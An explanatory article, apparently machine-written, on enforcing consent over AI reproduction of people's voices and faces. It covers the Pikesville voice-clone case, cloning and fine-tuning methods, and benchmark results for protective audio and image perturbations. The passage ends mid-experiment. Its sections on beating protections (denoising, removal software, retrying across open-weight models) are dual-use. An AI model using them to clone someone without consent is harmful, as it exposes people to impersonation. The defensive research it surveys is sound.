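# Enforcing consent over whose voices and likenesses generative models may reproduce

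## How models copy a particular person, and where consent can be enforced

Generative models can produce speech, song and images that people recognize as a particular real person. These realistic imitations are called digital replicas. Current speech models can make one from a few seconds of audio, and image models from a handful of photographs, without the person's consent or knowledge. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed measures to make consent binding. Some alter recordings and photographs before publication so that models copy them badly. Others edit the models, check requests at the services that run them, mark the output, restrict the sharing of models built to imitate one person, or give people a right they can enforce in court.

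In January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, then principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. According to prosecutors, Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had learned that Eiswert might not renew his contract. They said Darien opened a paid account with a voice-cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation between the two men in Eiswert's office in 2023 (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*). Investigators later found two recordings of that conversation on Darien's phone, according to WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI*. A forensic analyst detected traces of AI generation in the clip and concluded that someone had added background noise to make it more convincing.

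The school system removed Eiswert from his post, and he received threats. In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, which meant he accepted that the evidence would convict him but did not admit guilt. A judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Newsday reported that Maryland lawmakers had considered a bill that year against using AI to impersonate people but did not pass it. Eiswert sued the school system and Darien. The parties settled, but The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, could not obtain the terms.

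Darien gave a cloning service a recording to imitate. A model that learned a person's face or voice in training can also reproduce it when a prompt includes their name. Someone can also train a model further on images or recordings of a particular person so that it reproduces them.

### Prompting by name

Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, learned from billions of captioned pictures gathered from the web. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters, or weights. It is also a diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise ε to a picture. A neural network receives the noisy picture x_t, the noise level t and the caption c, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

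‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

averaged over many pictures and noise levels. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of a series of steps, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. If many training pictures of one face carried the same name, that name steers the steps towards that face. The weights hold this association as numbers that also serve everything else the model can draw, so there is no entry for the person that a developer could look up and delete.

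In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images of a person a model needs to copy their likeness. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, counted the training images of each, generated 1,000 images per person and scored the resemblance with a face-recognition model. Scores stayed near zero for people with few training images, then jumped once the number of images reached a threshold. In versions 1.1 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, the threshold was 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians; in version 2.1, it was 527 and 369. Ratings by 15 people closely matched the automatic scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

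These thresholds come from comparing different people within finished models, because retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person would have cost millions of dollars. The models are also old, and newer ones may have different thresholds. Still, the results suggest that a name prompt alone is unlikely to reproduce the likeness of most private people. Searching by name can also miss images of a person. The actor Thandiwe Newton looked like an exception, with 172 images and a high score, until the team searched for "Thandie Newton" and found another 12,177. A developer who tries to delete or block a person by name can miss other versions of the name in the same way.

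Song generators appear to retain voices in a similar way. *The Artist is Present* (2025) describes songs from the commercial generator Udio whose main vocal has the recognizable falsetto of Justin Vernon, who records as Bon Iver. The study treats this as its most direct evidence that Udio trained on Vernon's recordings, though it relies on how the songs sound, not on Udio's training records. Udio has since restricted some prompts. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) found that it replaces the names of real artists with generic descriptions. For example, "Taylor Swift" becomes a list of terms such as "synthpop" and "singer-songwriter". This filter changes the prompt but does not remove the voice from the model's weights.

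A prompt can point a model to a particular artist without naming them. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight song generator ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, without the artists' names, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier identified the artist 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance and 8.5 percent for a classifier using only word counts. A similar classifier using the finished audio was right 11 percent of the time. The music therefore carries some trace of the artist, but this isn't evidence that the model reproduced anyone's voice.

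### Copying from a reference

Zero-shot voice cloning can copy a speaker whose voice was not in the model's training data. The user supplies a reference recording at the time of use, and the model generates new speech in that voice with no further training. Many cloning models contain a speaker encoder, a network that reduces a recording to a speaker embedding. The embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that changes little with what a person says but differs considerably between people. Some image models use a reference photograph in much the same way.

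Qwen3-TTS, a family of speech models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. The model can use a speaker embedding, which is a numerical representation of the voice, or it can use a recording and its transcript as an example to follow. The second method preserves more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. Alibaba released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

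To judge a copy, researchers run it and a genuine recording through a speaker-recognition model, obtain the embeddings a and b, and compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Studies of cloning report this figure as speaker similarity, usually alongside the word error rate, the share of words that come out wrong in the generated speech, because a cloned voice must also be intelligible. In English, one Qwen3-TTS model reached a similarity of 0.83, against 0.76 for the commercial service MiniMax and 0.61 for an ElevenLabs model. The best Qwen3-TTS variant scored higher than both in all ten languages that Hu and colleagues tested. People who want to clone a voice therefore don't get a closer likeness by using either of those services, which could refuse them.

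A similarity score has meaning only relative to the recognition model and recordings used. In *Alania-2*, a report on a Turkish speech system, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested a cut-off of 0.45 on recordings of 13 people. It wrongly rejected 0.5 percent of genuine matches and wrongly accepted 0.45 percent of pairs from different speakers. But an instruction to change speaking style lowered a voice's similarity to its own plain version from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. Saygili and colleagues advise against reading much into differences below about 0.05.

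Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-source voice-cloning models in *RVCBench*. They found that longer reference audio made the copy more similar to the original voice, but most of the gain came from roughly the first 8 to 12 seconds, which is the length of many voicemail greetings.

### Fine-tuning on one person

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a small set of examples, in this case a few minutes of someone's speech or a few photographs of their face. DreamBooth, a widely used method for images, trains a model to connect a chosen word with the subject of those photographs. Verma and colleagues exclude this kind of fine-tuning from their question, and their threshold of several hundred pictures does not protect against it.

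The cheap form of fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns, with r much smaller than d. Saygili and colleagues use r = 32. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, LoRA then trains 65,536 numbers in place of 1,048,576.

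The system trains such an adapter on one to five minutes of speech, in about two minutes on a single graphics processor. Across four speakers, average similarity rose from 0.65 for a zero-shot clone to 0.77 for the adapter. The adapter is a small, separate file that its maker can send to anyone who has the same base model. The base model itself may contain nothing about the person the adapter reproduces.

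### What deletion from the training data achieves

If a singer persuades a developer to remove all her recordings from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, using her name in a prompt will no longer reproduce her voice. This works only if the developer also finds the songs she recorded with a band or under another spelling of her name.

But her records are still in circulation, and developers build zero-shot models to imitate people who were absent from the training data. *SoulX-Singer* (Qian, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source system for zero-shot singing, released with a benchmark that keeps test material strictly separate from training material. *HQ-SVC* (Bai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) comes with published code that converts one singer's performance into the voice of another who was not in the training data, without fine-tuning. A user of either tool could take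 one clean vocal track of hers as the reference.

Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model on her songs to restore what the developer removed. Saygili and colleagues measured similarity gains for speech, and singing may be harder to copy. That difficulty would limit the quality of the copy, but her absence from the original training data would add little to it. The deletion therefore protects her from people who know only her name, but much less from people who have a recording.

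### The points of control

Consent can take effect at several points between the publication of a recording and a lawsuit over the copy.

| Where | Measure | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The published recording or photograph | Protective perturbation: a small change that spoils attempts to copy the person | The person or their publisher, before release |
| The weights | Removal from training data; concept erasure, which edits an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen person; speaker unlearning, its counterpart for voices | The developer |
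| The hosted service, where users reach a model only through its provider's servers | Consent checks, filters on names, and opt-out registries (lists of people who refuse replication) | The provider |
| The output | Watermarks, which are hidden signals that a detector can read, and labels of origin | The developer or provider, and the platforms that look for the marks |
| Sites that share models | Refusal or removal of models fine-tuned on real people | The site's operator |
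| The courts | Liability for unauthorized replicas | The person copied, or a prosecutor |

Most of these would not have helped Eiswert. He could not have altered a recording that he never published, and no developer had any reason to erase a school principal from a model. Only the operator of the website that took Darien's money and audio could have asked whose voice it was before the clip was made. The court acted fifteen months after the clip spread.

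A consent rule also needs a default. An opt-in rule forbids copying anyone who has not agreed, while an opt-out rule allows copying anyone who has not refused. Under an opt-out rule, people have to find out that a service exists before they can refuse, and the service needs a way to recognize those who have. Under an opt-in rule, somebody has to establish that the person who agreed is the person in the recording. Alania-2 requires consent for every cloned voice, but for zero-shot clones it accepts the user's word that the speaker has agreed. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that there is no other safeguard against misuse of these clones.

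Consent to training is separate from consent to replication. Alania-2 was trained partly on 1,772 hours of speech from YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences, containing nearly 20,000 distinct voice clusters. The uploader of a video grants the licence and may not be the person speaking. The system's two built-in voices belong to no real person, so these speakers helped train a model that does not offer their voices. By contrast, the service could copy Eiswert whether or not its model had ever trained on his speech.

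Legislators can regulate replication without regulating training. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) describes a US bill that would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorized replicas. David Israelite, head of the National Music Publishers' Association, endorsed the bill in the same announcement and said that creators still need protection against unlicensed training.

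### Two tests

Someone who intends to ignore a refusal of consent will look for a way around any measure that enforces it, so it matters whether each measure still works after fine-tuning and when anyone can run the model's weights.

Fine-tuning can restore an ability that a developer removed or add one that a model never had. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) started from a model that generated video with sound but gave users no control over whose voice it used. After a comparatively short fine-tuning run with one added layer, the model could clone a voice from a short reference recording. In a test with 30 speakers, it achieved higher speaker similarity than five dedicated cloning systems. Leaving out a cloning feature is therefore weak protection once people can train the model further. An altered photograph is tested differently,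 by checking whether a model fine-tuned on it fails to learn the face.

A provider's ability to enforce consent depends on who controls the machine running the model. The provider of a hosted service can inspect every request and tighten its rules after a complaint. Udio, for example, can replace artists' names because every prompt passes through its servers. When a model's weights are open, people can run it on their own computers, where the provider can't inspect their requests and they can remove any filter that came with the software. Alibaba therefore cannot add a consent check to copies of Qwen3-TTS that people have already downloaded.

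## Altering voice recordings so that they cannot be cloned

People can add a protective perturbation to recordings of their voice before publishing them. This is a small change to the sound that leads a cloning model to extract the wrong voice, ideally while listeners notice no difference. Because the change is part of the file, it needs no cooperation from developers or services and can affect even an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer.

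### Computing the change

Let E(x) be the embedding that a cloning model's speaker encoder computes from a recording x. Protection software looks for a change δ to the recording that moves this embedding away from the speaker. Finding δ requires a cloning model, but speakers can't know which one somebody will use later, so the software uses a surrogate, a stand-in model whose weights are available.

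Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, writes the task as an optimization problem:

minimize over δ: SV(x₀, G(E(x + δ), c)), subject to H(x + δ, x) ≤ h

G is the cloning model, c is the text the clone will speak, and x₀ is a genuine recording of the same person. SV is the score from a speaker-verification system, which compares two recordings and accepts them as the same voice if the score passes a cut-off. H measures how different the altered recording sounds from the original, and h is the largest difference allowed.

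Solving this directly is slow, because the software would have to generate a new clone for every change it tries. With models that generate speech piece by piece, it is often infeasible. Most methods therefore drop G and SV and work on the embedding alone:

maximize over δ: d(E(x + δ), E(x)), subject to H(x + δ, x) ≤ h

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The software starts with a small δ and uses the surrogate's weights to calculate how each possible adjustment would move the embedding. It adjusts δ in the most effective direction, cuts back anything over the limit, and repeats this from dozens to thousands of times. The procedure resembles training a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the recording changes.

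Some methods push the embedding towards a particular other person instead of just away from the speaker. Xu picks that person from a bank of 100 speakers, choosing the one whose embedding is fifth-farthest from the original. With the cloning model FreeVC as surrogate, the protected recordings scored 3.80 out of 5 for quality on software that predicts listeners' ratings, compared with 3.38 when the embedding was only pushed away from the speaker.

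### Keeping it quiet

The simplest limit on the alteration is a cap on its size at every point in the recording. A fixed cap does not adjust for the loudness of the speech, so a change that is inaudible during a loud vowel can be easy to hear in a pause.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for poor sound quality from the objective. The result then depends heavily on the size of the penalty, as Xu found with an earlier method, AntiFake. With a small penalty, verifiers rejected about 96 percent of the clones that FreeVC made from protected speech, but the protected recordings scored only 1.57 for quality. A penalty ten times as large raised quality to 3.80 but cut the rejection rate to about 3 percent.

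Silence-the-Mimic, from October 2026, relies on masking, in which a loud sound makes weaker sounds close to it in pitch and time inaudible. The software divides the recording into small cells of time and frequency and estimates how loud a sound in each cell must be for people to hear it. It can change inaudible cells freely as long as they stay below that threshold, but it can change audible cells only slightly. After each step, it clips any cell that exceeds these limits. It also uses a penalty to discourage abrupt changes from one moment to the next. Without the penalty, the quality score with FreeVC fell from 3.80 to 2.74.

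Because clipping enforces the limit, Silence-the-Mimic doesn't need a long search for the right balance between quality and protection. It took 80 steps, compared with 1,000 for the standard setting of AntiFake and 4,500 for VoiceGuard, both earlier methods. Depending on the surrogate, Silence-the-Mimic took 1 to 4 seconds per utterance and VoiceGuard took 31 to 156. The largest difference was a factor of 45, on a cloning model called QuickVC. Most of the speedup comes from taking fewer steps. When AntiFake was also limited to 80, Silence-the-Mimic was only 1.6 times faster on average.

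### What each method disrupts

| Method | Target of the change | How it limits audible damage |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | The speaker embedding | A cap on the size of the change |
| VoiceGuard | The speaker embedding | A separate refinement stage that uses a model of hearing |
| AntiFake | The speaker embeddings of several models at once | A quality penalty during the search |
| SPEC | The training of a speech model | A cap on the size of the change |
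| SafeSpeech | The training of a speech model | The same cap, plus a quality penalty |
| Enkidu | The embedding from a speaker-recognition model | An adjustable strength and a goal of keeping speech intelligible |
| Silence-the-Mimic | The speaker embedding, moved towards another person's | A separate limit for each cell of time and frequency |

According to *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), AttackVC introduced the idea in 2021. AntiFake and VoiceGuard followed in 2023. AntiFake computes its change to a recording against a group of models, in the hope that the change will also disrupt models outside the group.

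SPEC and SafeSpeech are instead designed to spoil fine-tuning on a person's speech. Both use the speech model BERT-VITS2 as their surrogate, as does a related method, Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP). SafeSpeech builds on SPEC by adding a penalty for audible damage.

Enkidu computes one pattern per speaker and applies it to everything that person records. The pattern repeats along the recording, so it fits speech of any length, including a live stream. *FreeTalk* (2025) also offers a reusable pattern for each speaker, to avoid computing a new one for every file.

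### Protection against models outside the tuning set

Protection is strongest when the cloner happens to use a model that the software used to compute the change to the recording. Fan and colleagues tested AntiFake on recordings of 25 people and six cloning models. Two verification systems accepted no more than 6 percent of the clones made with the four models AntiFake had used, but between 33 and 46 percent of those made with the other two, OpenVoice and SeedVC. A cloner can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of being accepted, at least one of three would be accepted about 70 percent of the time.

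Xu tested whether changes computed on three open models would also protect recordings from cloning by ElevenLabs, whose weights are not public. Verifiers rejected 71.5 percent of the clones made from recordings protected with Silence-the-Mimic and 81.8 percent of those made from recordings protected with AntiFake. However, the AntiFake recordings sounded worse, scoring 2.30 for quality compared with 3.37 for Silence-the-Mimic.

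Altering a recording doesn't always prevent cloning, even when the changes are computed on the same model that the cloner uses. When Xu tested this with TriAAN-VC, three verifiers rejected between 43 and 68 percent of the clones. The rejection rates for the other three models were mostly above 94 percent. TriAAN-VC produces embeddings of varying length, which may make it harder to disrupt.

These rates are for verification software, and a clone that fails the software's check may still deceive a relative on the phone. Fan and colleagues included 20 listeners in their study, but Xu's results and the largest comparison of protections rely on automatic scores.

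### Eighteen models and four perturbations

For that comparison, part of RVCBench, Jin and colleagues altered clean audiobook recordings with SPEC, SafeSpeech, POP and Enkidu, and also with plain random noise, then gave them to their 18 cloning models as references. None of the 18 models had served as a surrogate, so every result tests transfer. The table shows, for ten of the models, the percentage of clones that a verifier accepted as the original speaker.

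| Cloning model | Unaltered recording | POP | Enkidu | SafeSpeech | SPEC | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndexTTS | 97 | 93 | 86 | 73 | 67 | 84 |
| GLM-TTS | 95 | 90 | 83 | 70 | 65 | 81 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 97 | 93 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 82 |
| MaskGCT | 94 | 87 | 78 | 64 | 58 | 66 |
| Higgs Audio | 94 | 89 | 81 | 54 | 47 | 56 |
| FishSpeech | 91 | 0 | 67 | 47 | 39 | 45 |
| F5-TTS | 94 | 88 | 81 | 36 | 27 | 16 |
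| OZSpeech | 84 | 73 | 29 | 22 | 19 | 18 |
| PlayDiffusion | 94 | 86 | 68 | 26 | 18 | 20 |
| Spark-TTS | 76 | 69 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

SPEC had the strongest effect overall. It cut acceptance for PlayDiffusion from 94 to 18 percent, the largest fall, but IndexTTS, GLM-TTS and CosyVoice 2 still passed about two times in three. StyleTTS2 had the lowest acceptance after SPEC, at 6 percent, but it had copied voices poorly even before, with 39 percent accepted. Jin and colleagues single out Spark-TTS and MOSS-TTSD v0.7 as fragile under both ordinary noise and protective perturbations. Qwen3-TTS, one of the best cloners in the test, still passed 90 percent of the time after Enkidu, the highest rate of the 18 models for that perturbation.

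POP gave speakers little protection. On 16 of the 18 models, it lowered acceptance by at most 11 percentage points. The other two, FishSpeech and MOSS-TTSD, produced unintelligible output. This is hard to attribute to POP, because louder perturbations left FishSpeech's output intelligible. A technical fault may be responsible.

Random noise was often about as effective as SPEC. In 12 of the 17 models with clear figures for both, acceptance after random noise was within 9 points of acceptance after SPEC, and in six it was lower. The random noise had an advantage because it was somewhat louder. Even so, much of SPEC's effect on the weaker models probably comes from adding noise at all, not from the noise's careful design. The design seems to matter more for strong cloners. With IndexTTS, GLM-TTS and CosyVoice 2, SPEC lowered acceptance by 16 to 18 points more than random noise did.

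The effective perturbations were also loud. Speech protected with SPEC or Enkidu had only about six times the power of the added perturbation, a ratio of 8 decibels. Predicted naturalness was between 1.4 and 1.5 out of 5 for SPEC, SafeSpeech and Enkidu. A speech recognizer got 34 percent of the words wrong in recordings protected with SPEC. POP damaged recordings less, with a predicted naturalness of 3.0, but was the least protective on nearly every model. At these settings, a podcaster or actor would have to publish noticeably damaged speech to get substantial protection.

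Xu's results suggest that a limit based on masking can do better, though Xu measured quality with different software and used smaller sets of mostly older cloning models. Jin and colleagues did not test Silence-the-Mimic, so how well it works against models such as IndexTTS and Qwen3-TTS is unknown.

### Cleaning a protected recording

Someone who suspects a recording is protected can try to clean it before cloning the voice. Jin and colleagues passed recordings altered with SPEC through a widely used speech denoiser. This reduced the distortion in some clones, but in most cases the clones were still less natural and less like the speaker than those made from unaltered recordings.

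This is partly because the denoiser made the speech sound better without recovering the details that identify the voice. The cleaned recordings' predicted naturalness rose from 1.40 to 3.23, indicating that much of the audible noise had gone, but their similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

Fan and colleagues report that software built to remove the protection from altered recordings raised the average acceptance rate for voice clones from below 20 percent to 71 percent on one speaker verifier and 82 percent on another.

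The two results are compatible because the tools were designed for different tasks. A general denoiser removes sounds that resemble background noise, without necessarily preserving what a cloning model needs. Fan and colleagues found the same weakness in tools from earlier research. Three of the five they tried against AntiFake left acceptance roughly unchanged or reduced it further. The two studies also used different perturbations and cloning models. The purpose-built software would probably work against SPEC, but neither study tested this.

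In practice, how well an altered recording protects a speaker depends on who is trying to clone it. Someone who uploads a clip to a cloning tool, gets a poor copy and tries an ordinary denoiser may well give up. A person with specialist software is much more likely to succeed, and the speaker can't strengthen the protection on copies already in circulation.

### What protection leaves exposed

A perturbation protects only the file that contains it. Cloning needs so little audio that one old unprotected interview can be enough for a good clone. Someone with years of podcasts online would have to replace every episode, and unprotected copies would remain on other people's computers. Protection is more useful to people who have published little so far, provided they protect everything from then on.

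Altering a recording also does nothing to protect recordings that other people make. Both Xu and Fan et al. assume that the cloner can't record the speaker and has to rely on published material. That assumption failed in the case of Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, whose voice was cloned from a recording of a private conversation, according to prosecutors.

Processing a recording after publication can also weaken its protection. *SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) describes imperceptible perturbations as vulnerable to common steps such as denoising and compression. Xu found Silence-the-Mimic more resilient. Verifiers rejected 98.8 percent of FreeVC's clones from protected recordings before processing, and more than 91 percent after four kinds of processing, including a temporary reduction in sampling rate.

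None of Xu's four tests used a lossy audio format such as MP3 or AAC. These formats save space by discarding sounds that people are unlikely to hear, and Silence-the-Mimic puts much of its change in those sounds. Websites often convert uploads to such formats automatically, and anyone who wants to clone the voice will then download the converted copy. A speaker would therefore need to know that the protection survives the conversion.

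Future models pose a harder problem, because a perturbation is fixed on the day of publication while developers keep releasing models with new encoders. Jin and colleagues report results for some newer systems in addition to their main 18. When recordings were altered with SPEC, a verifier accepted 39 percent of clones from FishSpeech but 63 percent from the newer Fish Audio S2. The figure was 40 percent for MOSS-TTSD v0.7 and 64 percent for MOSS-TTS v1.5. Two pairs of models can't establish a trend, and the newer systems were also better at cloning unaltered speech, but their developers didn't need to target SPEC for it to lose much of its effect. Customers have legitimate reasons to want models that cope with noisy recordings, and training models to do so may also weaken protection.

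### The work left to the speaker

These methods leave the work to the person who might be copied. At the average speeds Xu measured, protecting 1,000 utterances against a single surrogate would take about 36 minutes with Silence-the-Mimic, nearly 13 hours with AntiFake at its standard setting and more than 22 hours with VoiceGuard. Those times are for a data-centre graphics processor, which few speakers own. A publisher or hosting site could run the software for its users, but the users would then depend on that company's choices about strength and sound quality.

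Reusable patterns take less work but protect less well. Enkidu needs only one computation per speaker, but with IndexTTS it left acceptance at 86 percent, compared with 67 percent for SPEC. Speakers who want lasting protection would also have to watch for new cloning models, compute new perturbations and replace their files. This would not protect copies that others had already saved.

Altering recordings, like an opt-out rule, does not help people who have never heard of it, and an unprotected recording does not mean that its speaker agreed to cloning.

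### Protection against fine-tuning

Most of these results concern zero-shot cloning. Although SPEC, SafeSpeech and POP are designed to disrupt training, Jin and colleagues tested them only on recordings that models used as references. Their figures therefore don't show how well a model fine-tuned on protected speech would imitate the speaker. Similar alterations to photographs are meant to prevent fine-tuning on a face.

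Sang and Liu tested protection against training a voice-cloning model on the altered recordings. They mixed speech with audible background sound from a plausible place, such as an airport, a street or a park, rather than making inaudible changes. Listeners have less reason to find this kind of noise strange. Intelligibility hardly changed, scoring 0.986 out of 1 on a standard measure. The resulting clones' similarity to the speaker fell by 5.5 percent.

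The fall in similarity was statistically very reliable but small, close to Saygili and colleagues' threshold of about 0.05 for a meaningful difference. A copy that loses so little similarity may still be recognizable.

Jin and colleagues' experiments with competing voices also suggest that background sound has to be loud to interfere much with cloning. When another person's speech in the reference recording was 10 decibels quieter than the target speaker, Qwen3-TTS reached a similarity of 0.60, nearly the same as its 0.61 on clean audiobook recordings. Similarity dropped to 0.24 only when the other voice was 5 decibels louder than the speaker, and few people would publish a recording of themselves in which someone else is louder than they are.

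### Open weights help both sides

Protection software needs a model's weights to calculate which changes to a recording will move its embedding. Xu took speaker encoders from four open-source models, and AntiFake can combine several encoders because their developers released them. If every cloning model were available only as a hosted service, protectors would have to calculate changes on whatever substitute models they could find and rely on those changes also working on the hosted ones, as Xu did for ElevenLabs. Open models also let researchers test a protection on many systems before recommending it.

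The same access helps people who want to clone without consent. They can run a protected recording through several models on their own computer and keep the best result, with no provider to notice repeated attempts. In RVCBench, switching from PlayDiffusion to IndexTTS raised acceptance after SPEC from 18 to 67 percent. Having the weights also lets them train a model further on altered recordings so that it handles them better.

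A protector who knows which tools a cloner will use may still fail to prevent cloning. Fan and colleagues gave the protector access to both the cloning model and the cleaning software, and computed a perturbation designed to withstand both. The protector could only approximate the effect of the cleaning step, because exact calculation needed too much memory. A verifier still accepted more than 80 percent of the clones. The test covered only one protection method, AttackVC, and one cloning model, so a better perturbation may exist. But the protector has to find it before publishing the recording, after which the cloner can wait for better software.

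## Altering photographs so that models cannot be fine-tuned on them

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so software that alters photographs before publication must predict what an imitator's model will have learned after hundreds of training steps on the altered versions. By contrast, a protective perturbation in a voice recording has to work against a model whose weights stay fixed while it copies the voice.

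### How DreamBooth learns a face

DreamBooth, the method that most of these protections target, needs only three to five photographs, according to *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026). The imitator gives them a caption such as "a photo of sks person", in which "sks" is a rare string that will stand for the person. Training then reduces the loss

L_DB(θ) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + λ ‖ε′ − ε_θ(x′_t′, t′, c′)‖²

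averaged over random noise and noise levels.

The first term is the noise-prediction error that developers use to train the original model, applied to the person's photographs x and the caption c. Reducing it trains the model to associate the string with the face. In the second term, x′ is a picture that the original model generated from the general caption c′, "a photo of person". This term penalizes the model for losing its ability to depict other people, and λ sets the term's weight. After training, the imitator can put "sks person" into any prompt.

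### A prediction inside an optimization

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, set out the protector's task as one problem nested in another:

for each photograph i, choose δᵢ to maximize L(θ*, xᵢ)

where θ* minimizes Σᵢ L_DB(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ)

and no pixel changes by more than η

L is the noise-prediction error, the first term of the DreamBooth loss. In the second line, the imitator finds the weights θ* that best fit the altered photographs. In the first line, the protector wants those weights to do badly on the original photographs, which the imitator never sees. The third line keeps the alteration small.

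Solving this exactly would mean repeating the whole training run for every alteration the software tries. In Le and colleagues' tests, one run took 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The problem is circular, because computing the alteration requires a model already trained on the altered photographs. The protector also has to guess which base model and caption the imitator will use.

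Anti-DreamBooth approximates the solution in rounds, using a stand-in for the imitator's model. In each round, the software makes a temporary copy of the stand-in, trains the copy briefly on clean photographs of the person, and adjusts the alterations to increase the copy's error. It then trains the stand-in on the newly altered photographs, so that the stand-in changes roughly as the imitator's model would. A simpler variant trains a stand-in once on clean photographs and leaves it fixed.

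Le and colleagues took 50 people from each of two public collections, protected four photographs of each person, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected photographs. They compared the generated faces with the real ones using a face-recognition model, which gives a similarity score much like the one for voices. For people from the VGGFace2 collection, protection lowered average similarity from 0.63 to 0.33 and raised the share of images with no detectable face from 7 to 63 percent. Similarity fell less for people from CelebA-HQ, from 0.68 to 0.50.

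The fixed stand-in did about as well, with similarities of 0.33 and 0.48, so simulating the imitator's training in rounds gained little on this measure. On VGGFace2, however, the simulation left more images without a face. In a separate study, 40 participants looked at sets of six generated images and counted how many showed the right person. Protection lowered the average from 3.70 to 1.16, so about one image in five still showed the right person.

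### The part of the model that training leaves alone

PhotoGuard and Mist, two other protections from 2023, avoid much of this prediction. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of a picture, which a network called an encoder produces. PhotoGuard, designed to prevent unauthorized editing, alters a photograph so that its compressed version resembles that of a plain grey image, as Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Copying As Defense*. Mist combines a similar attack on the encoder with an attempt to increase the noise-prediction error. *DLADiff* (2025) describes the result as a model that generates a noisy pattern chosen in advance.

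DreamBooth retrains the network that predicts noise, and often the one that processes captions, but it does not change the image encoder. The encoder is therefore a fixed target for someone protecting a photograph. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, found that it is also the vulnerable part. When they bypassed the encoder and altered the compressed images directly, the alterations disrupted fine-tuning far less.

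*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) compares ten protections on photographs of 20 people, using LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. The score multiplies facial similarity by the share of images that contain a detectable face, so a lower score means better protection. Unprotected photographs scored 0.44, Anti-DreamBooth scored 0.31, and PhotoGuard and Mist both scored 0.15. PhotoGuard took about 4 seconds per photograph and Anti-DreamBooth 92.

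Park and colleagues' own method, the protective diffusion model (PDM), scored 0.06. It rests on a different idea of what spoils training. Let r be the model's error on an altered photograph, meaning its predicted noise minus the true noise, and let r* be its average error on one target picture that the protector has chosen. PDM makes the quantity

(r · r*) / ‖r*‖

as large as possible, which pushes the errors on all the photographs in the same direction. Park and colleagues follow an earlier explanation of why this works. A model that trains on altered photographs learns to compensate for its errors. If the errors share a direction, the compensation becomes one consistent bias, which then distorts everything the model generates.

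Their experiments fit that account. Altering the photographs to maximize the error raised its average size from 40.5 to 57.4, but the score on ten people fell only from 0.41 to 0.35. Pushing in the shared direction raised the error less, to 52.1, but cut the score to 0.07. A model's error on altered photographs before training is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from them. The choice of target also matters. When Le and colleagues steered Anti-DreamBooth towards a single target image in 2023, similarity on VGGFace2 stayed at 0.57.

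### Photographs that someone cleans first

An imitator can process the altered photographs before training on them. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four defences and found that none still worked after such processing.

Yang and colleagues designed AntiPure to withstand software that cleans protective perturbations from photographs. Its perturbation targets the cleaning software, which is itself a diffusion model, so it does not have to survive cleaning intact. The software's weights are fixed, so the perturbation can be designed without predicting how training will change them. The software is still hard to attack because it has no separate encoder to target, and it redraws only fine detail, so a perturbation can hardly change the overall structure of the face.

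AntiPure targets fine detail in two ways. It strengthens the finest patterns in each small patch of the cleaning software's predicted picture. It also makes the software's noise prediction for a wrong noise level resemble its prediction for the right one, so its corrections depend less on the picture's actual noise level. The cleaned photograph then contains faint speckles and odd textures, which fine-tuning amplifies.

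Yang and colleagues selected 50 people from each of the two collections that Le and colleagues used. They protected four photographs of each person with one of five methods, under the same limit on pixel changes, and cleaned every set the same way. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth or LoRA, generated 30 images per person and measured facial similarity. AdvDM is an earlier method for protecting artworks, and SimAC refines Anti-DreamBooth.

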